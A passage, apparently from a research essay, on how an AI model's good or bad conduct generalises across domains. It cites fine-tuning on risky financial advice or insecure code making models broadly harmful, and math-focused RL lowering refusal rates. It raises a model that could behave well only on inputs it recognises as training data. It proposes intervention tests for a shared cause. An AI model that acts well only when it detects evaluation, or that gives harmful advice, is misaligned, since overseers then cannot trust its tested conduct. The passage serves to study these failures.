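Good conduct in one domain is limited evidence of good conduct in others. The two models that gave matching answers about cheese had different values, and a model that can distinguish its training data from other inputs could behave well only on that data. A clear case of bad conduct shows that the model has some policy that produces it, while good conduct doesn't rule out such a policy.

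Fine-tuning a model on bad behavior in one domain may also lead to bad behavior in others. Some models fine-tuned only on risky financial advice became harmful more generally, as expected if fine-tuning had pushed them towards a broad idea rather than a rule about money. How far the behavior spreads can depend on the checkpoint, as it did when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code.

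Training unrelated to conduct can also change a model's conduct. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered Qwen's score for refusing harmful requests from 74% to 66% but barely changed Gemma's. Developers should therefore retest a model's conduct after any fine-tuning, even on a harmless subject, and shouldn't rely on results from another model.

Conflict examples can show which values or policies a model follows in a new domain, just as they can for strategies. An intervention can then test whether the behavior in both domains has a common cause. If removing a vector found in financial conversations also stops harmful medical advice, and the model can still answer ordinary medical questions, the two kinds of misconduct probably depend on the same change. If the medical advice stays harmful, something else in the model can produce it, and testing the fix only on financial questions would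 not have revealed this.
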